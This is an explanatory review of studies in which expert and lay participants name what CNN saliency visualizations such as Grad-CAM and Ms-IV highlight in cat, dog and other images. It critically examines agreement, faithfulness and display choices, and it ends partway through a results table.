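# Asking people to name what CNN saliency visualizations highlight: how studies with expert and lay participants are run and read

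## What a naming study is and what its participants look at

A naming study tests whether people can name what an image-recognition network responds to. Researchers take a trained network, make pictures that highlight the image regions it responds to, and ask a group of people what those regions show. If most people give the same answer, such as "the eyes" or "the muzzle", the researchers count the picture as interpretable. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) describes an early study of this sort with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023), 24 people named highlighted parts of cats and dogs.

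Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) remain central to computer vision alongside the newer vision transformers, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. A CNN that classifies photographs outputs a score for each class but no reasons for the scores. Users may want those reasons because a classifier can reach the right answer through a feature that its designers never intended, such as the background, and then fail on photographs without that feature.

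### From an image to a class score

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights, called filters, slide over this larger grid. At each position, the computer multiplies the filter's numbers by the numbers underneath them and adds up the products. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives an example with a 3 × 3 input holding the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order and a 2 × 2 filter holding 0, 1, 2 and 3. With the filter in the top left corner, the result is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The remaining positions give 25, 37 and 43. These four results form a feature map, the grid of one filter's responses across an image.

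The weights determine what a filter responds to. A filter with the weights 1 and −1 subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. On a white image with a black band down the middle, it gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. It therefore detects vertical edges and misses horizontal ones. In a working CNN, training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs match the labels of the training images. Because nobody designs the filters by hand, people have to find out afterwards what a given filter responds to.

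A full network stacks several such layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network in which each layer applies its filters and sets negative responses to zero. Some layers also keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps. The network takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and the 96 filters in its first layer produce 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 positions. The convolutional layers end with 256 maps of 6 × 6 positions, or 9,216 numbers in all. The last layers combine these numbers into one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

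Each position in a feature map corresponds to a place in the photograph, so a researcher can enlarge the map and lay it over the image. A position in a late layer draws on a much larger part of the photograph than one in an early layer. Early layers extract simple features such as edges, while later layers extract things a person might have a word for, such as car headlights, an example from *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020). Researchers who want names therefore tend to work with the later layers.

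### The pictures

A saliency visualization marks the regions of an image that a network, or part of it, responds to or that its output depends on. Participants in naming studies may see a heatmap for one decision, or a set of images for one filter or for a group of filters.

**A heatmap for one decision** colours each region of a photograph by how much it matters to the network's score for one class, such as "cat". Researchers can compute this heatmap in several ways.

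- *Gradient maps.* Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate how strongly the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map shows the size of that effect, whatever its direction, and for a colour image it takes the largest value among the colour channels.
- *Grad-CAM.* Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. For each feature map Aₖ they calculate how the class score changes with the response at every position, and average those values into a single weight αₖ. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the feature maps with negative values set to zero, or ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). It is coarse, 14 × 14 positions in the networks they describe, and has to be enlarged to cover the photograph.
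- *Occlusion maps.* Zeiler and Fergus slide a grey square across the photograph and record the probability of the correct class each time. A region matters if the probability drops when the square covers it.

What participants see depends on the visualization method. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several methods on one photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produced nearly the same fine-grained picture for the cat class as for the dog class. Grad-CAM marked only the cat for the cat class and only the dog for the dog class. The occlusion maps resembled Grad-CAM's but took far more computing.

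**A set of images for one filter** shows what the filter responds to rather than explaining an individual decision. Researchers run a large image collection through the network and show together the images that produce the filter's strongest responses. Zeiler and Fergus show nine per filter, and Zhou and colleagues show 60. Marking the region responsible for the response in each image also helps. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's sets, the image patches appear to have little in common, but the visualization shows that the filter responds to the grass in the background. To find such regions, Zhou and colleagues covered a small part of each image, at about 5,000 different positions in turn, and recorded how much the filter's response changed.

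Names for such a set can also come from an automatic procedure. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes one that compares each filter's responses with 1,825 concepts already outlined in a reference collection and assigns the best match. This is quick and repeatable, but it can only return names in the collection.

A study can show participants **a set of images for a group of filters**, because one layer can have hundreds of filters, too many for a panel to name, and many of them respond in the same places. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues divide each image into patches and record which patch activates each filter most. They group filters whose patches lie close together across many images. Participants then see a set of images in which the regions that matter to the group are brighter than the rest. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi,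 De Santis and colleagues, 2024) also groups filters, but separately for each photograph, so its participants see one picture per group instead of a set.

### Where, but not what

A heatmap holds one number for each location, so it can show where something important lies but not what it is. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a Grad-CAM map that highlights the area around a cat's nose for the prediction "cat". The nose is the obvious explanation, but the network could also be relying on the whiskers or the muzzle fur, which are in the same place. The heatmap might look much the same in all three cases.

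A sharper heatmap would still not show which features of the highlighted region the network used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) discusses a heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's black eye and the red stripe on its head, but leaves unclear whether colour, shape or both mattered. Another example is a network that estimates age from faces. Its heatmaps mark the eye region for a small child, a young adult and a person over 60, but the paper's further analysis points to large irises and round eyes in the child, and to heavy wrinkles in the oldest face.

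Someone therefore has to supply the name, often the researcher who writes the figure caption. Achtibat and colleagues, whose method adds example images to the heatmap to show the "what" as well, acknowledge that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their own subjective reading of the examples. In a naming study, a panel makes this judgement instead. Zhou and colleagues expected tags from naive annotators to be less biased.

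Showing participants a set of images narrows down what the highlighted feature could be, but only if the images differ in the right way. Suppose a group of filters responds to whiskers. Participants could work that out from a few photographs in which the whiskers are separate from the nose. If every photograph shows a cat's face from the front, the nose, whiskers and fur always appear together, and a participant who answers "nose" cannot discover the mistake.

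### Concepts, labels and the people who give them

Here, a concept is something a person can recognize across images, such as an eye, a wheel or a striped texture. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues define concepts as combinations of features that form a semantic meaning, which generally implies that the features lie near each other. Zhou and colleagues let their workers sort concepts into six types: simple elements and colours, materials, regions, object parts, whole objects, and scenes.

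Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also call each group of filters a "concept" before anybody has named it. It is safer to keep the two meanings apart, since the study is meant to test whether the group corresponds to anything a person would recognize.

A concept label is the word or list option that a participant gives for the highlighted region. Labels and concepts do not match one to one: "muzzle" and "snout" may stand for the same concept, while two people who both answer "face" may have different things in mind. The panel is the set of people who label the visualizations in one study. Panels can include:

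- computer experts, who work or have trained in computing. They do not necessarily know anything about neural networks; a database administrator would qualify.
- lay participants, who have no computing training. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues call them "non-computer experts", and their lay group includes people from medicine and mathematics.
- domain experts, who know the pictured subject well, such as an ornithologist looking at birds.

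The last category can overlap with either of the other two. An ornithologist without computing training is both a lay participant and a domain expert, and may write "malar stripe" for the mark on the flicker's head that most people would call a red stripe.

### Three separate claims

Suppose nearly everyone on a panel answers "nose" for the cat picture. Concluding from this that the network recognizes cats by their noses treats three claims as one, though each needs different evidence.

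*People agree on a name.* The participants' answers alone can establish this, using either a simple count or a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

To check whether a name fits the highlighted region, somebody has to compare the label with the picture. People can agree on a name that fits badly, particularly if they recognize the subject of the photograph. Bianchi and colleagues hide everything outside the highlighted region because participants shown a highlighted patch of grass may otherwise call it "soccer field", which describes the photograph but not the patch.

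Participants who see only pictures cannot establish that the network uses what a name refers to, however many of them take part. De Santis and Bianchi make the same point about their own labels in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability of CNN-based Image Classification*, the thesis behind the soccer-field paper. They write that if people can classify an image by a certain feature, the network may do so too, but it need not.

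Saying that a network "uses" a feature can mean that a filter responds to it or that the output depends on it. In one photograph of a car that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the bodywork, yet the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. Participants who named this feature map "text" would be right about both the region and the filter, but wrong to infer that the network identified the car by its text. Achtibat and colleagues also caution that a strong response inside the network is not always useful for the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a visualization or label reflects what the network uses to reach its decision. Testing it requires an intervention, such as covering the named feature and measuring how the output changes.

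Participants can also disagree on a name when the network is responding to something specific. The mouth, eyes and nose have everyday names, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the parts of a face that matter for visual recognition might be different ones. A network could rely on some configuration of cheek and shadow for which no word exists, and participants would then give scattered answers. Low agreement is evidence that people lack a shared name for the picture, not that the network has learned nothing in particular.

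### The steps of a naming study

1. Prepare the images: choose the network, decide which decisions, filters or groups of filters to show, and produce the visualizations.
2. Ask the question, either with a fixed list of answers or with free text in which participants use their own words.
3. Measure agreement, after merging spellings and synonyms if the answers are free text.
4. Compare computer experts with lay participants, or whichever groups the researchers recruited for the panel.
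5. Check whether the agreed label is true of the network.

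## How 24 computer experts and lay participants named parts of cats and dogs

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues wanted to explain CNNs to people without computing training. They thought maps of every pixel's importance were too hard for this audience to read, and they did not want to decide beforehand which concepts to look for in a network, so they developed two procedures. MAGE (Maximum Activation Groups Extraction) sorts a network's feature maps into groups, and Ms-IV (Multiscale Interpretable Visualization) highlights the parts of a photograph that matter to one of these groups.

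The researchers used two standard CNNs, VGG16 and ResNet-18, both already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced the last layer of each with one that has two outputs, cat and dog, and continued the training on 19,891 photographs of cats and dogs. On 5,109 other photographs, ResNet-18 classified 97.9% correctly and VGG16 98.6%.

### Grouping feature maps with MAGE

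MAGE groups the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by where they respond most strongly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut each photograph into square patches that do not overlap.
2. Feed each patch to the network and record the feature maps.
3. For each feature map, find the patch that excites it most. The measure is the 1-norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the responses in the map.
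4. Write down the position of that patch, as a column and a row. Do the same for every other photograph, and join the positions into one long list for each feature map.
5. Cluster the feature maps whose lists are similar. The researchers used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own centre.

Suppose three photographs are each cut into two columns and two rows of patches. Feature map A responds most to the top left patch in the first photograph, the top right in the second and the bottom left in the third, so its list is 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2. A feature map with the same list would be in A's cluster, while one with the list 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2 would probably be in a different one.

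For the real networks, the researchers used 512 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and recorded each feature map's five strongest patches in each photograph. With two coordinates per patch, every feature map had a list of 512 × 5 × 2 = 5,120 numbers. The researchers tried patch sizes from 2 to 56 and settled on 4. Small patches produced more clearly separated clusters but captured less that a person could interpret. They chose the number of clusters beyond which adding more no longer made the groups much tighter, which was 9 for VGG16 and 11 for ResNet-18.

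MAGE compares feature maps only by where they respond, so it can group one that reacts to whiskers with another that reacts to the shape of the nose. A name such as "muzzle" may then describe the location well but cover several distinct features.

### Lighting up the photographs with Ms-IV

A cluster is only a list of feature maps. To show what it does in a particular photograph, the researchers set all the feature maps outside the cluster to zero, so that only the cluster contributes to the output. Take a photograph of a dog. They run a set of dog photographs through this reduced network and rank them by their raw "dog" score, from highest to lowest. Then they black out one quarter of the chosen photograph, run it again, and see how far it moves in the ranking. The number of places is the importance of that quarter:

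importance = |old position − new position|

Suppose five dog photographs have scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. Blacking out the top left quarter of the third photograph lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.35. The photograph falls from 3rd to 5th place, so the quarter scores |3 − 5| = 2. If blacking out the bottom right quarter lowers the score only to 0.48, the photograph stays in 3rd place and that quarter scores 0.

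The researchers call this measure Class-aware Order Correlation, or CAOC. They first define it as a correlation between the two rankings, but use the simpler count of places because only one photograph changes at a time.

After scoring the four quarters, they keep those that reach a set fraction of the highest score. They divide each remaining quarter into four smaller patches, black these out one by one, and continue until the patches reach a minimum size. Each spot in the photograph gets a total, which is the sum of the scores of all the patches that covered it. They then multiply the photograph by these totals, which keeps important parts bright and darkens the rest, so participants see an eye or ear itself rather than a coloured blob on top of it.

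The fraction affects how much of the animal is visible. At 0.25, large areas stay bright, while at 0.9 only the most important patches do. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used 0.75 when they compared Ms-IV with other methods, but they do not give the value for the participants' pictures. Anyone repeating the study would need it, because participants might answer "face" when a wide area is bright and "eye" when a narrow one is.

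Because the formula counts places, a part can score 0 even when hiding it lowers the photograph's score substantially. In the example above, the top photograph could drop from 0.90 to 0.75, as large a fall as the one that scored 2, and still be first. The researchers regard this as an advantage. They argue that the network has less information where few photographs have similar scores, so a change there should count for less. A patch also gets the same score whether hiding it moves the photograph two places down or two places up, so a bright region may contain something that counted against "dog".

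In a separate test that didn't involve naming, the researchers compared Ms-IV with LIME, which divides a photograph into segments and estimates how much each one contributes to the network's decision. For 512 photographs, they hid the region that each method had marked as most important. Hiding the Ms-IV region changed the network's output more than hiding the LIME region did in 72% of photographs for VGG16 and 69% for ResNet-18. But hiding the Ms-IV region changed the predicted class, cat or dog, in only 8% of photographs for either network, compared with 3% for VGG16 and 6% for ResNet-18 when the LIME region was hidden.

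In another test, the researchers altered 30 photographs to change the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class. The correlation between the original and new Ms-IV pictures was 0.34 for VGG16 and 0.26 for ResNet-18, where 1 would mean no change. LIME was less stable, with correlations close to 0, while Integrated Gradients, a pixel-level gradient method, was more stable, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.43. These were deliberate worst cases, but they show that the bright region can move even when the predicted class stays the same.

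### The naming task

The researchers chose six clusters from each network and made a set of pictures for each, 12 sets in all. Each set contained 16 photographs, 8 of cats and 8 of dogs, highlighted for that cluster. They took the photographs from a ranking of 512, starting at position 100, because they suspected that the very top and bottom contained outliers. Participants therefore saw fairly typical examples instead of the strongest ones, which Zeiler and Fergus and Zhou and colleagues had shown.

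For each set, participants said which animal part the lighter regions corresponded to, once for cats and once for dogs. Of the 13 proposed concepts, ten appear in the published results: eye, muzzle, ear, paws, forehead, mouth, whiskers, below the eyes, between the eyes, and background. Several of these overlap, so someone looking at the lower half of a cat's face could reasonably choose muzzle, mouth or whiskers.

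The panel came from Brazil and France. Its 11 computer experts worked in industry and academia. The 13 lay participants included people from outside academia and people from three broad fields, in similar numbers:

- the humanities, which here meant sociology, geography and architecture
- the biological sciences, represented by medicine and physical education
- the exact sciences, represented by mathematics.

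They were at different educational stages, from undergraduate to postgraduate, so the group probably had more formal education than the general public.

### What the participants answered

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues report that fewer than three of the 13 concepts received most of the votes for each cluster. Eyes and muzzle came up most often. The table below lists the leading answers described in the paper's figure captions.

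| Network and cluster | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cluster 0 | eye, muzzle | eye, ear |
| ResNet-18, cluster 1 | eye | eye |
| ResNet-18, cluster 2 | eye, muzzle | eye, forehead |
| ResNet-18, cluster 6 | mix of eye, muzzle and forehead | muzzle |
| ResNet-18, cluster 9 | no clear concept | eye |
| ResNet-18, cluster 10 | eye, below the eyes, whiskers | muzzle |
| VGG16, cluster 1 | background | eye, between the eyes |
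| VGG16, cluster 2 | eye | eye |
| VGG16, cluster 3 | muzzle, eye | muzzle |
| VGG16, cluster 4 | muzzle, eye | muzzle, mouth |
| VGG16, cluster 5 | eye | muzzle, paws |
| VGG16, cluster 6 | ear | muzzle, eye |

The captions are inconsistent in two places. For ResNet-18's cluster 1, one caption includes "muzzle" among the answers for dogs and another does not. In the captions for VGG16's clusters 3 and 5, the cluster "seems not to detect" the listed parts. This is probably a mistake, because another caption lists the same parts as detected by cluster 5.

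The results are less clear-cut than the summary suggests. For cats, ResNet-18's clusters 6 and 10 each have three leading answers, which fits "fewer than three" poorly. The researchers describe ResNet-18's cluster 9 as not well formed for cats, and VGG16's cluster 1 highlighted the background in cat photographs. None of these four is among the five clusters presented in the main text as examples of high agreement.

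Eye or muzzle is among the leading answers in 21 of the 24 cells of the table. The answers therefore look consistent, but they do little to distinguish the clusters and give a rather coarse account of what each one contributes. ResNet-18's cluster 1 and VGG16's cluster 2 have the same label for both animals, and so would many others if only the first answer counted. Participants may also have favored eyes and muzzles because people tend to look at an animal's face.

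Participants gave other clusters different names for the two animals. VGG16's cluster 6 highlighted the ears of cats but the muzzle and eyes of dogs. This can happen because Ms-IV ranks cats by their "cat" score and dogs by their "dog" score, and the same feature maps can differ in importance for the two scores. But such a cluster is hard to call a concept in the ordinary sense, because its name differs between the cat and dog halves of the photographs.

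### Gaps in the report of the naming task

It is hard to judge how strong the agreement was, because Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues give no agreement coefficient and "most of the votes" could mean anything from 13 of the 24 participants to all of them. They also do not say whether a participant could choose more than one part. If the form allowed only one choice, "eye and muzzle" means that some participants chose the eye and others the muzzle, but if it allowed several, nearly everyone may have chosen both.

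The comparison between computer experts and lay participants has a similar problem. The researchers write that there was agreement about concepts for both groups, but they do not list each group's label counts or report a significance test. This could mean that the members of each group agreed among themselves, or that the two groups chose the same labels. If all the computer experts answered "muzzle" and all the lay participants answered "mouth", for instance, each group would agree internally but the two groups would not agree with each other.

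The paper also does not say which language the questions were in. Participants from Brazil and France may have read the list in Portuguese, French or English, and a translated word does not always cover the same part of the face. This matters most for options that name neighbouring parts, such as muzzle and mouth.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues published the study in *Information Sciences* in March 2024. In the journal abstract, they still conclude that people can agree on the concepts of the clusters and detect bias in a network.

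### Twelve people label 200 single pictures

In a separate check, 12 people labelled individual pictures instead of sets, choosing from 14 labels. The researchers took five clusters from each of the two networks and ten photographs from each cluster. They visualized each photograph with both Ms-IV and LIME, which produced 200 pictures.

The figures measure how consistently a cluster received the same label across different photographs, not how much participants agreed with each other. With Ms-IV, the most common label covered between 30% and 70% of a cluster's ten photographs, and at least 60% in five of the ten clusters. The highest figure was 70%, for "muzzle" in one VGG16 cluster and "eyes" in one ResNet-18 cluster. With LIME, the most common label never covered more than 50%. LIME also highlighted the background more often, especially with ResNet-18, where the average was 38%, compared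 with 10% for Ms-IV.

Ms-IV was therefore the better of the two methods, but in half of the clusters no single label fitted more than four photographs out of ten. In the naming task, participants saw eight cats or eight dogs together and gave an answer for the whole set. If the bright region moves from the eyes in one photograph to the muzzle in the next, a participant has to choose the part that seems to be highlighted most often. Several participants can make the same choice even though the label is wrong for many of the photographs.

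The researchers ran a similar check on birds without asking people to name the parts. They trained both networks to distinguish warblers from sparrows, using photographs already marked with the positions of parts such as the beak, nape and tail. A computer found the centre of each bright region and assigned it to the nearest part. With Ms-IV, the two most common parts in a cluster together accounted for only about 20% of the photographs on average, and around a quarter of the regions lay outside the box outlining the bird.

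This is much lower than for cats and dogs, though the two checks are not quite comparable. The bird collection counts left and right wings as separate parts, which splits the total for wings. Choosing the part nearest the centre of the bright area can also give the wrong answer. If both eyes are bright, the centre lies between them, and the nearest part may be the beak or forehead, where a person would have answered "eyes".

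### Choosing between a normal and a biased network

The same 24 participants also did a second task, which had a correct answer. The researchers trained another ResNet-18 on only 100 photographs, 50 of dark cats and 50 of beige dogs. A network can learn to separate these cats and dogs by coat colour. The researchers then paired picture sets from this biased network with sets from the normal ResNet-18. For each of eight pairs, participants chose the network that seemed to highlight only the parts important for telling cats from dogs. The researchers did not explain to them what bias in a neural network is.

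| | Chose the normal network | All answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer experts | 73 | 88 | 83% |
| Lay participants | 76 | 104 | 73% |
| Total | 149 | 192 | 78% |

The shares differ slightly from the 82% and 77% in the article, which the researchers appear to have rounded down. Both groups did better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, and the computer experts were ten percentage points ahead. With so few people, judging whether a gap of this size could be due to chance requires a statistical test that accounts for each person having answered eight times.

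The result supports the claim that people can often pick out the network with the more sensible-looking pictures. This is narrower than the conclusion Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues draw, that their visualization helps even non-specialists analyse a model. Nobody asked participants what was wrong with the other network. They may have rejected pictures with bright patches on the background or the body without thinking of coat colour. They could hardly have learned about colour from the pictures, which show only where a network responds.

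### Later work by the same researchers

*Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024), a follow-up study, asked participants the missing question. It made the pictures with a new method, xAiTrees, which hides regions that follow the outlines in a photograph rather than square patches. The method starts with small regions and merges them into larger ones. One version, Tree-CaOC, still scores each region by how many places the photograph moves in a ranking.

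They then trained three networks on deliberately one-sided photographs. In the first set, all the cats were on cushions; in the second, all the dogs appeared with grids, such as fencing; and in the third, all the cats were with humans. The 34 participants came from South America, Europe and Asia, and more than half had no expertise in AI. For each of ten visualization methods, participants saw five photographs and, underneath, the same photographs with the important parts highlighted, and had to say what those parts were. The instructions told them to answer "Not identified" if they found nothing in common in most of the pictures.

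The researchers counted a bias as detected if a participant named the background or the actual cause, such as the cushion, and as identified only if the participant named the cause. The table's last column shows how well each network recognized the one-sided class in ordinary photographs.

| What the one-sided class always appeared with | Ms-IV: detected / identified | Tree-CaOC: detected / identified | Accuracy for that class in ordinary photographs |
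|---|---|---|---|
| Cats on cushions | 29.4% / 14.7% | 46.9% / 18.8% | 84.8% |
| Dogs with grids | 23.5% / 17.6% | 59.4% / 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Cats with humans | 29.4% / 17.6% | 57.6% / 36.4% | 81.0% |

With Ms-IV, only five or six of the 34 participants could name the cause. In the 2023 study, 78% of answers picked the normal network from Ms-IV pictures. The two figures come from different networks and people, and guessing helps far more with two options than with an open list of causes. Still, the results suggest that recognizing the better of two networks is much easier than working out what the worse one has learned.

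Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that Tree-CaOC gave the best results for all three biases. But in their figures, ACE, a method that groups similar image segments, led participants to detect the grids slightly more often (61.7%), and another version of xAiTrees led more participants to identify the humans (39.4%). With 34 participants, these differences amount to about one person. The researchers list the small number of volunteers as a limitation.

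The network trained on dogs with grids recognized only 37.8% of dogs in ordinary photographs, so it evidently depended on the grids. The other two networks had learned something about cats as well, because they still recognized more than 80% of cats without the usual cushion or human. Participants who said the highlighted part was the animal count as having missed the bias, but for these two networks they may have been partly right.

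When shown Grad-CAM visualizations for the network that depended on grids, all the participants named the animal, and none named the grid or the background. If agreement were the only measure, this visualization would have counted as a complete success.

The follow-up improved on the 2023 study by printing the wording of the form, letting participants answer that they saw nothing in common, and planting biases that have names. But it did not report the answers separately for experts and non-experts, so it did not retest the earlier comparison between the groups. Another part of the form asked participants to choose the picture that best showed representative parts of an animal. They tended to prefer highlights that covered the whole cat or dog over those that marked small regions. The highlights people prefer may therefore not suit a naming study, because when the whole dog is highlighted,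 there is little to name except "dog".

Two other papers by members of the group replace asking people for names. In *Transforming gradient-based techniques into interpretable methods*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024) simplify noisy pixel maps and judge the result by calculation. They draw the smallest convex outline around the most important pixels, to imitate how people group nearby points. They consider an outline simpler if it is smaller, and better if hiding its contents changes the output more. This evaluation is easy to repeat, but a small, compact region may still be one that nobody can name.

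Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) choose the names first in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, which studies software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They divide each photograph into 13 areas with fixed meanings, including the eyes, the nose and the background. Then they estimate how much each area matters to the network in 200 photographs and combine the results into one ranking. Every area already has a label, so no panel has to agree on one, but the method can only find what is on the list. The researchers left out hair and ears, partly because earlier work had found the ears less influential than the eyes, so the ranking would not show whether a network relied on either. They acknowledge that categories chosen by people may bring human bias into the explanation.

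## Preparing the images that participants will name

Before participants can name a filter or a group of filters, the researchers must decide how many photographs to show, which ones, and how to mark the important regions. These decisions can change the names participants give, even though the network stays the same.

### One photograph or a set

Participants who see a set of photographs can look for what recurs, which a single heatmap cannot show. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much extra examples help. They showed people photographs that strongly activated one feature map of Inception V1, a CNN. Participants then picked which of two new photographs also activated the map strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 73% of the time after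 seeing one example, and 91% after seeing nine examples of the strongest responses and nine of the weakest.

The gain comes from two changes at once, but accuracy tended to rise with either. Examples of weak responses are easy to add to a naming study, although Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues did not use them. Such examples would help participants distinguish features that usually appear together. If they include cats whose noses are visible but whose whiskers are outside the frame, "nose" becomes an unlikely answer.

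Predicting a response is easier than naming its cause, because people can match two pictures by a texture they could not describe. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose the correct photograph. The 91% therefore should not be read as the share of people who could have named the cause.

Borowski and colleagues also gave different participants different photographs for the same feature map, whereas the 2023 study used one fixed set for each cluster. If the cats in a set all happened to have large, bright eyes, the whole panel would have seen the same misleading sample.

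### Strong responses or typical ones

Perhaps the most common way to check a description of a neuron (a single unit of a network, such as a filter) is to collect ratings of the images that activate it most, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), for example, three raters per neuron judged whether a machine-made description matched the neuron's ten most activating images. Such images give participants the best chance of seeing a pattern, but they can also make a feature look more consistent than it is.

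Suppose a filter's ten strongest responses all come from photographs with eyes. The description "eye" fits all ten, but the filter may not respond to most other eyes in the collection, and its weaker responses may come from buttons and wheels. Researchers can use these ten images to measure only what *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls recall, the share of strong responses that fit the description.

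A neuron's weaker responses can have different causes from its strongest ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's responses into five bands, from weakest to strongest, and looks for a description of each band. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. Someone who saw only images from the top band would have no reason to suspect the other causes.

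Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested descriptions against the whole range of a neuron's responses. They took descriptions from five automatic methods for 100 random neurons in each of two networks. Online workers marked which photographs contained the thing described, and the researchers correlated these marks with the neuron's responses. The best method's correlation averaged 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16.

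Some of this shortfall comes from the workers, who gave wrong answers about 13% of the time in a trial run, and some from the fact that a yes-or-no mark cannot exactly match a graded response. Oikarinen and colleagues also suspect that methods that use only the strongest responses produce descriptions too specific for the weaker ones. The best of the five methods was the only one designed to fit the whole range of responses.

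A more informative design would divide the ranking into bands and ask participants to name each one. If they answer "muzzle" for the top band and "grass" for the middle one, they have found something that the strongest responses alone would not show. A random sample of all photographs would not solve the problem, because most of them would not contain the feature. The fairly typical photographs in the 2023 study avoid the extremes but still come from only one part of the range. Using bands would make the task longer, and with five bands, the 12 sets in the 2023 study would become 60.

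### Marking the region

There are several ways to show participants where to look.

| Marking | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Colour overlay | Shows degrees of importance | Hides the photograph's own colours |
| Brightness | Keeps colour and texture visible | Pale areas can look highlighted when they are not |
| Shading over everything else | Leaves the surroundings faintly visible | Participants may guess from the surroundings |
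| Cropping | Enlarges small parts | Removes position and surroundings |
| Hard threshold, or mask | Makes clear what is inside the region | Treats slightly and highly important areas alike |

Ms-IV, the method in the 2023 study, shows importance through brightness by multiplying each pixel by its importance. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a black ear with a value of 30 and an importance of 1 stays at 30, while a white paw with a value of 220 and an importance of 0.3 drops to 66. The paw is still more than twice as bright as the ear, so a participant asked to name the "lighter regions" could reasonably answer "paws".

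Ms-IV also rescales the scores within each photograph at every patch size, so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. Hiding the most important patch might move one photograph 150 places in the ranking and another only three, but both patches would score 1, so participants cannot tell which highlight marks a large effect. Using one scale for the whole set would show the difference, but some photographs would be almost entirely dark.

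The measure of importance can also affect which regions are highlighted. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues compared their ranking measure with the change in the network's output. The two measures mostly highlighted the same regions, but in one photograph of a dog, only the ranking measure highlighted a paw.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether the way a saliency map is displayed affects people's judgement. They drew Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks, and showed each type to a different group of 30 people. Of the 90 participants, 49 came from the recruitment site Prolific and 41 were college students. Each person completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw a photograph with an object outlined and nine versions of the same saliency map, drawn with different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and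 selected every version that captured the object well.

A third of the maps covered too much, a third too little, and a third overlapped the object only partly. The researchers measured fit as the area shared by the highlight and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect fit scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

The type of display had no significant effect by itself, but it changed how strongly the fit affected participants' selections. When the fit rose by 0.1, participants selected about 0.85 more of the nine versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps, and 0.44 more with masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, and another accepted three of the nine masks. Zhao and colleagues think that people use the gradations in a heatmap to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a mask doesn't allow.

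Participants were also more tolerant of highlights that covered too much, selecting an average of 3.6 of the nine versions for these maps, compared with 2.4 for maps that covered too little. In a naming study, participants might therefore still call a highlight an eye when it spreads from the eye to the muzzle. But participants in this experiment knew which object to look for and did not have to name anything, so the effect on names could be larger or smaller.

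### The method and the kind of photograph

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2024), Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed participants only the most important 5% of each photograph and blacked out the rest. They used a ResNet-152 network trained on photographs of places and chose the visible 5% in four ways. Two were computer methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides a photograph into regions and ranks them by the importance of their pixels. The other two used the areas that people in an earlier study had looked at or drawn around.

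The study used 60 photographs, ten from each of six classes. Participants read a class name, such as "desert", then saw part of a photograph and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, with 24 people, a wrong name could come from any other class. Participants could therefore reject "desert" for a dark square without knowing what the square was. In the second experiment, with 24 new people, the wrong name always came from the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table gives the error rates for this harder version.

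| What the photographs showed | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (lighthouses, windmills) | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Indoor scenes (offices, dining rooms) | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
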